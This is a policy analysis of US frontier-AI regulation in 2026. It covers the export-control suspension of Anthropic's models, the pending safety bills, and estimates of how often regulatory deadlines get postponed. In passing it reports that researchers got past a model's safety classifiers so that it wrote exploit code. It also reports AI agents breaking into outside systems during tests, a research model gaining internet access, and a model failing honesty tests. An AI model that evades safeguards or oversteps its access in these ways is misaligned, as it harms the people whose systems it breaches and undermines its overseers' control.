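The change from "at least" to "up to" matters as much as the cut from 90 days to 30. The draft set a 90-day minimum for developers that took part, whereas the signed order sets a 30-day maximum, so a developer that offers two days is still following it.

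Staged releases narrow the difference in time between the signed order and the draft. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the signed order, the government could have access from 1 September, 61 days before the public. If the draft's 90 days were counted back from the public release, the government would have had access from 3 August.

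The process also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was weak at hacking would fall outside it. Because the tests are classified, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will be covered, whereas it could with a threshold based on computing power.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order itself to block a release, but another clause preserves the powers they already have under other laws.

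The postponement lasted 12 days, among the shortest delays to any of the rules covered here, but the review period shrank by at least two-thirds in that time. The chemical industry and New York's AI developers also won their largest concessions before a binding date existed.

### The June suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answer. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

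Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on the evening of 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

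Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks argued it could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, but outsiders could repeat them because the other models were available. It also reported that the government's own testers at CAISI had tested both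 Fable 5's original safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the letter, and the improved ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after losing it. He warned in his letter that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the Tunisian site Noqta.

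In the same month, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI described this as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and the department doesn't have to consult the public first. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

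The letter cited two legal grounds. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A Commerce regulation allows a licence requirement if an export might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. To apply these to people using a chatbot, Commerce needed to show that:

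- an AI model is a technology covered by the export rules;
- letting people use it over the internet releases that technology to them;
- the risk of diversion justifies a licence requirement for every foreign national.

Each of these claims was new or disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had abandoned, covered only model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, but ordinary users never receive the weights.

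Commerce itself had said, in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes even object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. If a company can give object code to a foreigner in the United States without making an export, it is hard to see why a model's answer should count as one.

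The military intelligence rule was also a poor fit because it concerns particular users in particular countries, while the letter covered Canadian accountants and Russian intelligence officers alike.

Commerce could argue that access can amount to release because of distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests another defence, that a model's answers might include "technology", which the rules define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. He judged the legal basis plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter targeted the models themselves and didn't name any controlled item that their answers could help someone build.

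An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which made most of the customer's requests to the court moot. Short freezes of federal rules have often escaped court review in a similar way.

### Emergency power without a standing rule

The June letter differs from the other rules in this record because it gave Anthropic only a few hours to prepare, too little time to organise a campaign for delay. Medical device makers had years to prepare and then got more time. The government also showed that it was willing to stop sales of a widely used product, which a court had doubted it would ever do to the largest carmakers. But stopping one developer's newest models for 19 days was much less disruptive than stopping a large carmaker's sales would have been, because customers could use the developer's older models or its competitors'.

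The letter did not create a pre-deployment requirement. It arrived three days after release, and after Lutnick withdrew it, no other developer had to test anything. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), noted that the directive was not based on a formal testing process or on agreed thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release.

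Export law also based the restriction on nationality, although the alleged danger was a cyberattack. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, including criminals, while a foreign engineer employed to fix the safeguards could not have used it. By shutting off Mythos 5, the government also temporarily deprived partners of a tool they were using to find and repair vulnerabilities. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the suspension did not improve safety.

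Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, but confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law did not require. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licences, according to S&P Global (2026). When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order.

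His answer suggests that the review is less voluntary than it appears. A developer that refuses it breaks no law but risks a sudden export restriction after release. That threat may persuade developers to cooperate, but it could fail if a court rules that remote access is not an export, and it depends on officials who may treat companies differently. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Shortly before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise concludes that Congress would have to set standards and define a process.

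### The bills

In July 2026 members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills. The most developed proposal on frontier safety was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would require large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. The very largest developers would also have to hire independent verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, for ongoing assessments.

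The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk," according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to a model that escapes during a company's own tests, a case the EU's AI Act may not cover.

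Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block models it judged unsafe. The senators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the tests. Another bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models for 45 days before release, failed to advance on 29 September.

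Anthropic also circulated a draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives its terms. Developers would have to test their frontier models, disclose the findings and have the models independently evaluated. An evaluator that found a listed type of imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

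| Proposal | Main duties | Who could stop a model | Needed before the duties could work | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published framework, incident reports, independent verification for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce rules on frameworks, and licensed verifiers | November revision would override only less strict laws |
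| Senate draft | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Government, subject to challenge in federal court | Agreement on who runs the tests | Would override them |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, disclosure and independent evaluation | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Would override some, such as California's |

None of these proposals had produced a binding start date. Even if the FRONTIER Act were enacted, its verification duty could not work until Commerce had written the rules and licensed enough verifiers. A shortage of verifiers could then become an argument for postponement, as it did with medical devices.

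The proposals also differ on whether a model stays available during a dispute. Under the Senate draft, the government could block a model first and the company could then sue. Anthropic's proposal would keep the model available until Commerce convinced a judge that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

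That test would probably have prevented the June suspension, because Commerce would have had to show that the bypass itself created a risk on that scale. If less capable models could already write the same exploit, a judge would have had little reason to single out Fable 5. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's high threshold would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it could leave the government unable to act until the danger was well advanced.

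The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. In most of the cases in this record, companies could keep selling while a late regulator prepared. Under this bill, a delay in setting up the agency would instead prolong the pause, so developers would want the agency to open as soon as possible. But a president or Congress could extend the pause indefinitely by failing to set up the agency.

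### Preemption and the gap between laws

Preemption is the main thing a federal bill could offer developers. In December 2025 Trump ordered work on a national framework that would override state AI laws that "stifle innovation," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He could not override those laws by order, because an executive order alone does not repeal a state's law.

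Supporters of preemption argue that one national standard is cheaper to follow than many state ones. Opponents fear that Congress will replace working state laws with something weaker. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the case for its October draft depends on whether it is strong enough.

Preemption can also cause a delay that neither Congress nor a regulator announces. Suppose Congress passes a law on 1 July 2027 that overrides state frontier laws immediately but starts its own duties on 1 July 2029. California has required developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Developers could stop in July 2027 and would have no equivalent duty for two years. If Congress then postponed the federal duties by a year, the gap would grow to three years. The federal law's slippage would be only one year,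 although the public would have gone three years without the requirement.

Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties apply. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which Politico reported in November, would reduce the problem by leaving stricter state laws alone. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

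### China, cost and the September accord

The main argument against a federal duty is that it would slow American developers while Chinese ones continued. If a Chinese company can release an equally capable model during the review, the delay does little to protect the public. Anthropic's tests in June offer some support for this. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced the disputed exploit, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not take that ability away from attackers.

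But the same finding also supports testing. A review before release could have compared Fable 5 with models already available and shown that this ability was not new. The argument from China is also weaker for abilities that only the leading American models have, because an early release would give foreign spies and criminals something they could not get elsewhere.

The cost of a review depends heavily on how long it lasts and when it starts. A 90-day wait after a model is finished would cost its developer a quarter of a year's sales, while a 30-day review during the developer's own final tests might cost almost nothing. Having no standing rule also did harm, since Anthropic and its customers lost both models for 19 days without warning. A review before release would not have ruled this out, because outside researchers often find new ways around safeguards after release.

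Supporters of a federal duty reply that, in 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during the companies' own tests. These break-ins are a strong argument for overseeing development, but a test required only before public release could have come too late to prevent them.

Trump responded with a voluntary accord, which he and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. AP reports that the accord left room for future regulation, although Trump has encouraged "self-policing." Companies that want to avoid a law can cite the accord as evidence that they are already acting. But a company that has voluntarily accepted external auditors can't easily object to a law by arguing that nobody is able to audit it.

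### After the November midterms

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most Senate bills would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and all Democrats agreed, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

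In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines concerns about frontier safety with local complaints about electricity and construction, so it does not measure support for compulsory model testing. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

By early December, lawmakers had not agreed on which safety measures to pass or whether to override state laws. They also disagreed about who should write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders opposed one because it would take work from their committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write legislation.

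Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. Its priorities include protecting children, limiting electricity costs and respecting intellectual property. A bill on those subjects might be easier for Trump to sign, but it could leave out pre-release testing. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, was more hopeful about federal regulation than a year earlier and saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

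The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not become law lapse with it. Trahan would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and take it through committee from the beginning.

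## What the record of postponements predicts

If Congress passes a frontier safety law in 2027, it will have to set a date for developers to comply, and earlier laws give some idea of how likely that date is to be postponed. Twelve rules in this record had a legal start date that has since arrived or moved. Governments postponed seven of them, at least four more than once. Eight of the twelve have their own sections above. The other four are American train control, the EU's deforestation rules, and AI rules in South Korea and China.

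### Train control

Positive train control is equipment that stops a train automatically to prevent accidents such as collisions. Federal safety investigators asked for a study of the idea in 1970, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*. In 2008, after a commuter train crash at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, Congress required railroads to install the equipment by the end of 2015.

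In 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. It also required the US Department of Transportation to give railroads that met certain conditions until the end of 2020, but only to finish operational work, not to install hardware. In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the equipment was running on all 57,536 route miles that needed it.

House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats (2020) welcomed the news but noted that accidents the equipment would have prevented had happened during the 12-year wait. Accidents before 2016 would have happened on the original timetable too, so only the later ones can be attributed to the postponement.

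The requirement covered only a few dozen railroads, and the car emission limits also applied mainly to a few large companies. Regulating only a few firms therefore does not by itself prevent a postponement, which weakens the explanation that the EU's model rules started on time because they covered few companies.

### The Deforestation Regulation

The EU's Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood. A company may sell these products in the EU only if they were produced legally and without deforestation, and it must record the location of every plot of land they came from. Large and medium-sized companies were to comply from 30 December 2024, and small ones from six months later.

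In October 2024 the Commission proposed delaying the EUDR by a year after requests from industries and governments around the world, according to Mondaq's *EU Legislator's Amendment To The EUDR*. It proposed further changes a year later, citing faults in the IT system companies use to file their statements. Lawmakers extended the delay by another year, and the Council adopted the change on 18 December 2025, twelve days before the duties would have begun.

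The second delay also reduced companies' duties. Only the company that first puts a product on the EU market now has to file a full statement, and the smallest producers file one simplified declaration. Lawmakers also removed books and newspapers from the law (Nawaro, *Deforestation Regulation Officially Postponed Again*, 2026). Many companies had already prepared for the 2025 date, according to *What to Expect on the EU Deforestation-Free Regulation in 2026* (The National Law Review, 2026), so some had probably paid for work the law no longer requires.

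### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule in January 2026, but the government held back fines for at least the first year. It includes risk-management duties for AI systems trained with very large amounts of computation. In *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026), an Amazon Web Services policy head praised the year of guidance, saying duties work best when standards and guidance already exist. His company benefits from lenient enforcement, but EU lawmakers accepted much the same argument when they postponed the high-risk AI rules.

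Despite the guidance, companies were still complaining six months after the Act took effect about the criteria for deciding which AI counts as "high-impact," according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

China published interim rules on generative AI in July 2023, and they took effect about a month later, on 15 August. Providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials narrowed the rules before publishing the final version, which excludes AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

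China's system also lets the regulator hold back a single service when officials are slow, while the rule stays in force. In the EU, by contrast, a backlog at the notified bodies led lawmakers to postpone the deadline for all older medical devices.

The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill, so there is no date to measure a delay from.

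### The cases side by side

The table gives the general dates and leaves out extensions for individual companies, except for train control.

| Rule | First date | Latest date | Slippage | Means of deferral | Main reasons given | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car emission limits | Model years 1975 and 1976 | 1980 and 1981 | 5 to 6 years | EPA suspensions, then acts of Congress | Unready technology, fuel prices, recession | Interim limits, and a weaker nitrogen oxide limit |
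| US automatic restraints | July 1973 | September 1986 to September 1989 | 13 to 16 years | Agency amendments, a court ruling, suspension, rescission | Poor test method, public resistance, weak car industry | A demonstration fleet that carmakers later dropped |
| US train control | End of 2015 | End of 2018, or 2020 for some railroads | 3 to 5 years | Act of Congress | Difficulties installing it nationwide | Hardware due by 2018 |
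| EU chemicals registration | 2010, 2013, 2018 | Same | None | Extensions for individual companies | Late test data | Lighter testing, agreed before adoption |
| EU medical devices | May 2020; May 2024 for older devices | May 2021; end of 2027 or 2028 | 1 year; 3 years 7 months or more | Amendments | Pandemic, few notified bodies, unready firms | Deadlines to apply for a certificate |
| EU Deforestation Regulation | December 2024 | December 2026 | 2 years | Two amendments | Unready firms, faulty IT system | Lighter duties |
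| EU high-risk AI rules | August 2026 and 2027 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 12 to 16 months | Amendment | Late standards and authorities | Some lighter duties, and a new ban on certain sexual images |
| EU general-purpose model rules | August 2025 | Same | None | None | None | A first year without fines, set in the original Act |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | February 2026 | June 2026 | 5 months on paper, never enforced | Amendment, court order, non-enforcement, weaker law | Complexity, unready firms | Loss of most preventive duties |
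| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Same | None | None | None | No release test |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Same | None | Enforcement discretion | Time for guidance | A year or more without fines |
| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | Same | None | None | None | Narrower scope, agreed before adoption |
| UK frontier AI bill | None | None | Not measurable | Never introduced | | |
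| US federal testing duty | None | None | Not measurable | Never enacted | | |

Governments delayed four of the seven postponed rules at least twice: the emission limits, the restraint rule, the device rules and the deforestation rules. Two others are harder to classify. Colorado replaced its law after one delay, and Congress wrote both train control extensions into a single act. If both count as second postponements, the total rises to six. Lawmakers have postponed the EU's high-risk AI rules only once, but they did so as recently as July 2026.

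The length of the first delay was a poor predictor of the total delay. The EPA first suspended the hydrocarbon limit for one year, but the limit took effect five years late. NHTSA's first change to the airbag date added only a month.

Long delays also tended to end in lighter requirements. Congress weakened the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, the second delay of the deforestation rules cut some of the paperwork, and the Commission proposed lighter device rules in 2025. Train control is the main exception, since railroads eventually had to equip every mile the law required.

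Train control resembled the device rules in tying extra time to a defined part of the work, which officials could check.

Lawmakers completed three of the EU's postponements between six and 32 days before the duties were due to begin. They could therefore still postpone an EU date that is two months away.

Long preparation periods did not prevent postponement either. Railroads and makers of older medical devices each had seven years, while providers in China had about a month. Lawmakers tend to allow more time for harder duties, so this comparison does not show that shorter periods work better.

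### When the agency is late

The seven postponements delayed duties that firms already had. When a US agency misses its deadline for writing a rule, nobody has to announce a postponement. Researchers have studied late rulemaking much more thoroughly than postponed duties, but their figures measure how agencies behave, so they cannot be added to the count of postponed rules.

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) presents data on how often US agencies face deadlines and what effects the deadlines have. According to its main figures, as reported in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025), about 8 percent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. Agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for the most significant actions. Given sampling error, the second average could be anywhere from about 413 to 603 days.

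Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines made agencies only modestly faster. They also found that agencies facing a deadline were more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. A deadline for AI safety requirements could therefore produce a quicker rule with less outside scrutiny.

The largest count of missed deadlines comes from Atherley (2015), who used a program to collect entries from the government's public list of planned regulations. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* found 4,320 statutory deadlines for 58 agencies between 1995 and 2014, of which nearly 2,700 had usable information. Agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines and met between 46 and 51 percent, depending on which deadlines he included.

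That range is probably generous to the agencies. Atherley relied on dates they reported themselves, resolved vague dates in their favor, and counted interim rules as finished. Agencies met nearly 80 percent of the deadlines that courts set. He attributes part of the difference to how hard it often is to find anyone with the legal right to sue over a statutory deadline.

Some agencies and laws did worse than average. Wu cites a 2005 government audit that found the EPA had missed 256 of 338 deadlines (76 percent) under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required more than 400 rules within a year. Agencies had written 224 of them by May 2023, almost 13 years after the Act passed. Some of those deadlines may have been impossible to meet, because Congress often sets short deadlines after a crisis. It might do the same after a serious AI incident.

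*Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (Lavertu and Yackee, 2014) compares when agencies said they would finish rules with when they did, using rules proposed over ten years. A statutory deadline made an agency more likely to finish a rule, but it also made the agency's target date less accurate, usually because the rule was late. An agency has an obvious reason to announce the statutory date even if it doubts it can meet it.

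Agencies sometimes delay rules deliberately. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Its results support the theory that agencies hurry when the political climate is favourable to a rule and wait when it is not. If Congress passed a frontier AI law that the president disliked, the Commerce Department might write the rules slowly.

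These findings matter for bills such as the FRONTIER Act, whose verification duty cannot work until the Commerce Department writes rules for it. If Congress set a deadline of 1 January 2029 and the department were as late as the average for significant actions, the rules would arrive in late May 2030, giving developers almost 17 more months even if none of them had asked for a delay.

### A base rate for postponement

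Laplace's rule is a simple way to turn a small number of past cases into an estimate. If governments postponed k of n rules, the estimated chance that they will postpone the next one is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession starts by assuming that every postponement rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. In effect, it adds two imaginary cases to the real ones: one requirement that was postponed and one that took effect on time. This keeps the estimate from being 0 or 100 percent when there are only a few real cases and all had the same outcome.

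A rule counts as postponed in the calculation below if, after it became law, someone moved its general start date or suspended it. Seven of the twelve rules were postponed (k = 7, n = 12), so the estimate is 8/14, or 57 percent. The table repeats the calculation for smaller groups. Its last column gives the range that would contain the true rate with 90 percent probability if the formula's assumptions were correct.

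| Reference class | Postponed | Estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules with a start date | 7 of 12 | 57% | 36–78% |
| Rules requiring a pass before sale or release | 5 of 6 | 75% | 48–95% |
| Rules requiring a pass judged by someone other than the firm | 2 of 3 | 60% | 25–90% |
| All duties that do not require a pass | 2 of 6 | 38% | 13–66% |
| All AI rules | 2 of 6 | 38% | 13–66% |
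| Frontier-model rules in the EU and California | 0 of 2 | 25% | 2–63% |
| The same, with South Korea's Act | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1–53% |

Six of the rules require a pass, meaning that a product must meet some standard before sale, regardless of who judges it. Only one of them, China's security assessment, started on time. The other five are the emission limits, the restraint rule, the device rules, the deforestation rules and the EU's high-risk AI rules.

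Some of these classifications are debatable. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice may not release a model until they judge its risks acceptable, which resembles a pass. Adding the EU's model rules to that group gives five postponements in seven cases and lowers the estimate from 75 to 67 percent. South Korea's year without fines could also count as a postponement, since companies can ignore the law during that time with little penalty. That would raise the estimate for all rules from 57 to 64 percent. If only delays of more than a year count, Colorado's no longer qualifies, and the estimate for all rules falls from 57 to 50 percent.

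The choice of reference class affects the estimate much more than any of these adjustments, moving it from 20 percent to 75. A federal law that barred developers from releasing a frontier model until it passed a test would belong to both the class with the highest rate and the class with the lowest. China's rules come closest to combining the features of both classes, but they cover chatbots of every size, and officials there did not need a legislature's agreement. The calculation cannot show whether the outcome for the federal law would be more like that of a medical device rule or that of SB 53.

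The frontier figures also depend heavily on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule puts the chance of postponement at 50 percent before any cases are counted, and two laws that took effect on time lower it only to 25 percent. Those two laws are consistent with a true postponement rate as high as 63 percent.

The ranges are also too narrow, because the rule treats the twelve cases as independent, and related cases provide less information than independent ones. Five of the cases come from the EU, where the same institutions can reuse a method of delay from one law to the next. Companies may also learn from each successful delay.

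By the same arithmetic, four second postponements in seven cases give a 5/9 chance, or 56 percent, that a postponed rule will be postponed again. The broader count of six in seven gives 7/9, or 78 percent. These estimates apply most obviously to the EU's high-risk AI rules, now due in December 2027.

An estimate for a US law that depends on agency rules must also account for whether the agency meets its own deadline. If the agency has a 50 percent chance of doing so, and the date for developers then has a 75 percent chance of not being postponed, the duty has only a 38 percent chance of starting on time. The 75 percent figure is the optimistic one from the frontier class.

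### Cases missing from the count

Nobody drew the twelve rules at random, and delayed laws are easier to find than punctual ones.

The EU's methane rules, for example, would have required importers of oil, gas and coal to monitor and report methane emissions from January 2027. In July 2026 the Commission waived penalties for three years, and in October it proposed a one-year delay, according to Arab News' *EU countries, Parliament agree to delay methane regulation by two years* (2026). France and the United States had pressed for the delay, and governments feared that importers could not find enough compliant fuel during the disruption from the war with Iran. Negotiators settled on two years. Parliament approved the deal by 341 votes to 224, and the Council has yet to formally endorse it, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers*.

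Adding the methane rules would raise the estimate for all rules from 57 to 60 percent. But they came to public attention because of the delay, and adding every such case would keep raising the estimate. *11 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda*, a news roundup from Miljö & Utveckling, reports that the methane rules were delayed and that some chemical labelling changes were moved from 2028 to 2030. Adding both would raise the estimate to 63 percent. There is no comparable list of EU environmental rules that started on time that month, because on-time starts are rarely news.

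To see roughly how much this bias could matter, suppose a postponed rule is three times as likely to attract attention as a punctual one. The five punctual rules would then stand for 15, and the share postponed would fall from 7 of 12 (58 percent) to 7 of 22 (32 percent). The factor of three is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The bias may also be smaller, since EU chemicals registration is in the record because it kept its dates.

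The count omits proposals that never become law, because they have no start date to miss, and this biases it in the opposite direction. If California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's abandoned bar on dangerous releases were counted as failures alongside the two frontier laws that took effect on time, the estimate would rise from 25 to 50 percent. Adding the British bill would raise it to 57 percent.

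The average delays reported in studies of agencies also understate the true delay, because they cannot include a rule that an agency never issues, which has no finishing date. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat such a rule as the extreme form of a missed deadline.

It helps to separate the chance that a duty becomes law from the chance that its date then holds:

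chance of starting on time = chance of enactment × chance that the date holds

If a hypothetical federal testing bill had a 30 percent chance of enactment and then a 75 percent chance of taking effect on schedule, its testing requirement would have about a 23 percent chance of starting on time. Most of the risk in this example is that the bill is never enacted, so a developer that wants to avoid the requirement would do better to oppose the bill than to wait and ask for a later date.

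### Published predictions

Lawyers and officials have also made predictions about particular dates, usually without giving odds. For AI rules, they have mostly warned of specific threats, such as xAI's lawsuit, which could delay Colorado's replacement law.

Official assurances have a mixed record. In July 2025 the Commission said it would not delay the AI Act for the time being, but four months later it proposed a delay. In January 2026 the commissioner responsible for the deforestation rules gave a similar assurance, saying she did not favour reopening the law, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)* (2026). According to the National Law Review, a third delay was also unlikely because it could endanger the law itself.

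That prediction still looked sound in late October, when Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) described the law as about to start. By that point in both previous years, the Commission had proposed a change. Miljö & Utveckling reports that the Commission also began legal proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to appoint or notify the authorities that will enforce the law. These proceedings are better evidence that the Commission intends to keep the date than a statement made a year ahead. In 2025, by contrast, it treated the lateness of national authorities as a reason to postpone the high-risk AI rules.

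## How regulating a model differs from regulating a product

Judging by past rules, the chance that a frontier testing law will be postponed is between 20 and 75 percent, depending on which of those rules it most resembles. Frontier models differ from cars, medical devices and chemicals in ways that make some start dates easier to keep and others harder.

### Few firms and no factories

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. This makes postponement somewhat less likely, because a regulator can examine each company's readiness and give a late one its own extension without moving the date for everyone. But the US government postponed deadlines for carmakers and railroads, which were also few in number.

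The lack of factories probably matters more, and it also makes postponement less likely. A carmaker had to choose a design and order tools long before a deadline, and if its cars failed certification, its assembly lines would stop. An AI developer has no production line to convert, and if a new model isn't ready, customers can keep using the old one. A regulator can therefore hold back a release without putting factory workers out of work or leaving hospitals short of supplies.

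Developers moved several of their own dates in 2026. OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests, including some for honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

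Developers have also delayed training. On 20 September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted better security and alignment (behaviour that matches human intentions), and that no particular incident prompted the decision.

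| Decision | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | About 4 months | Much of a lead of several months, in Amodei's view |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | 11 days | A "competitive cost", according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra | Nearly 2 months until GPT-6.2 | Sales of a newer model in the meantime |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, from November | At least 6 weeks | Possible loss of revenue and of ground to competitors |

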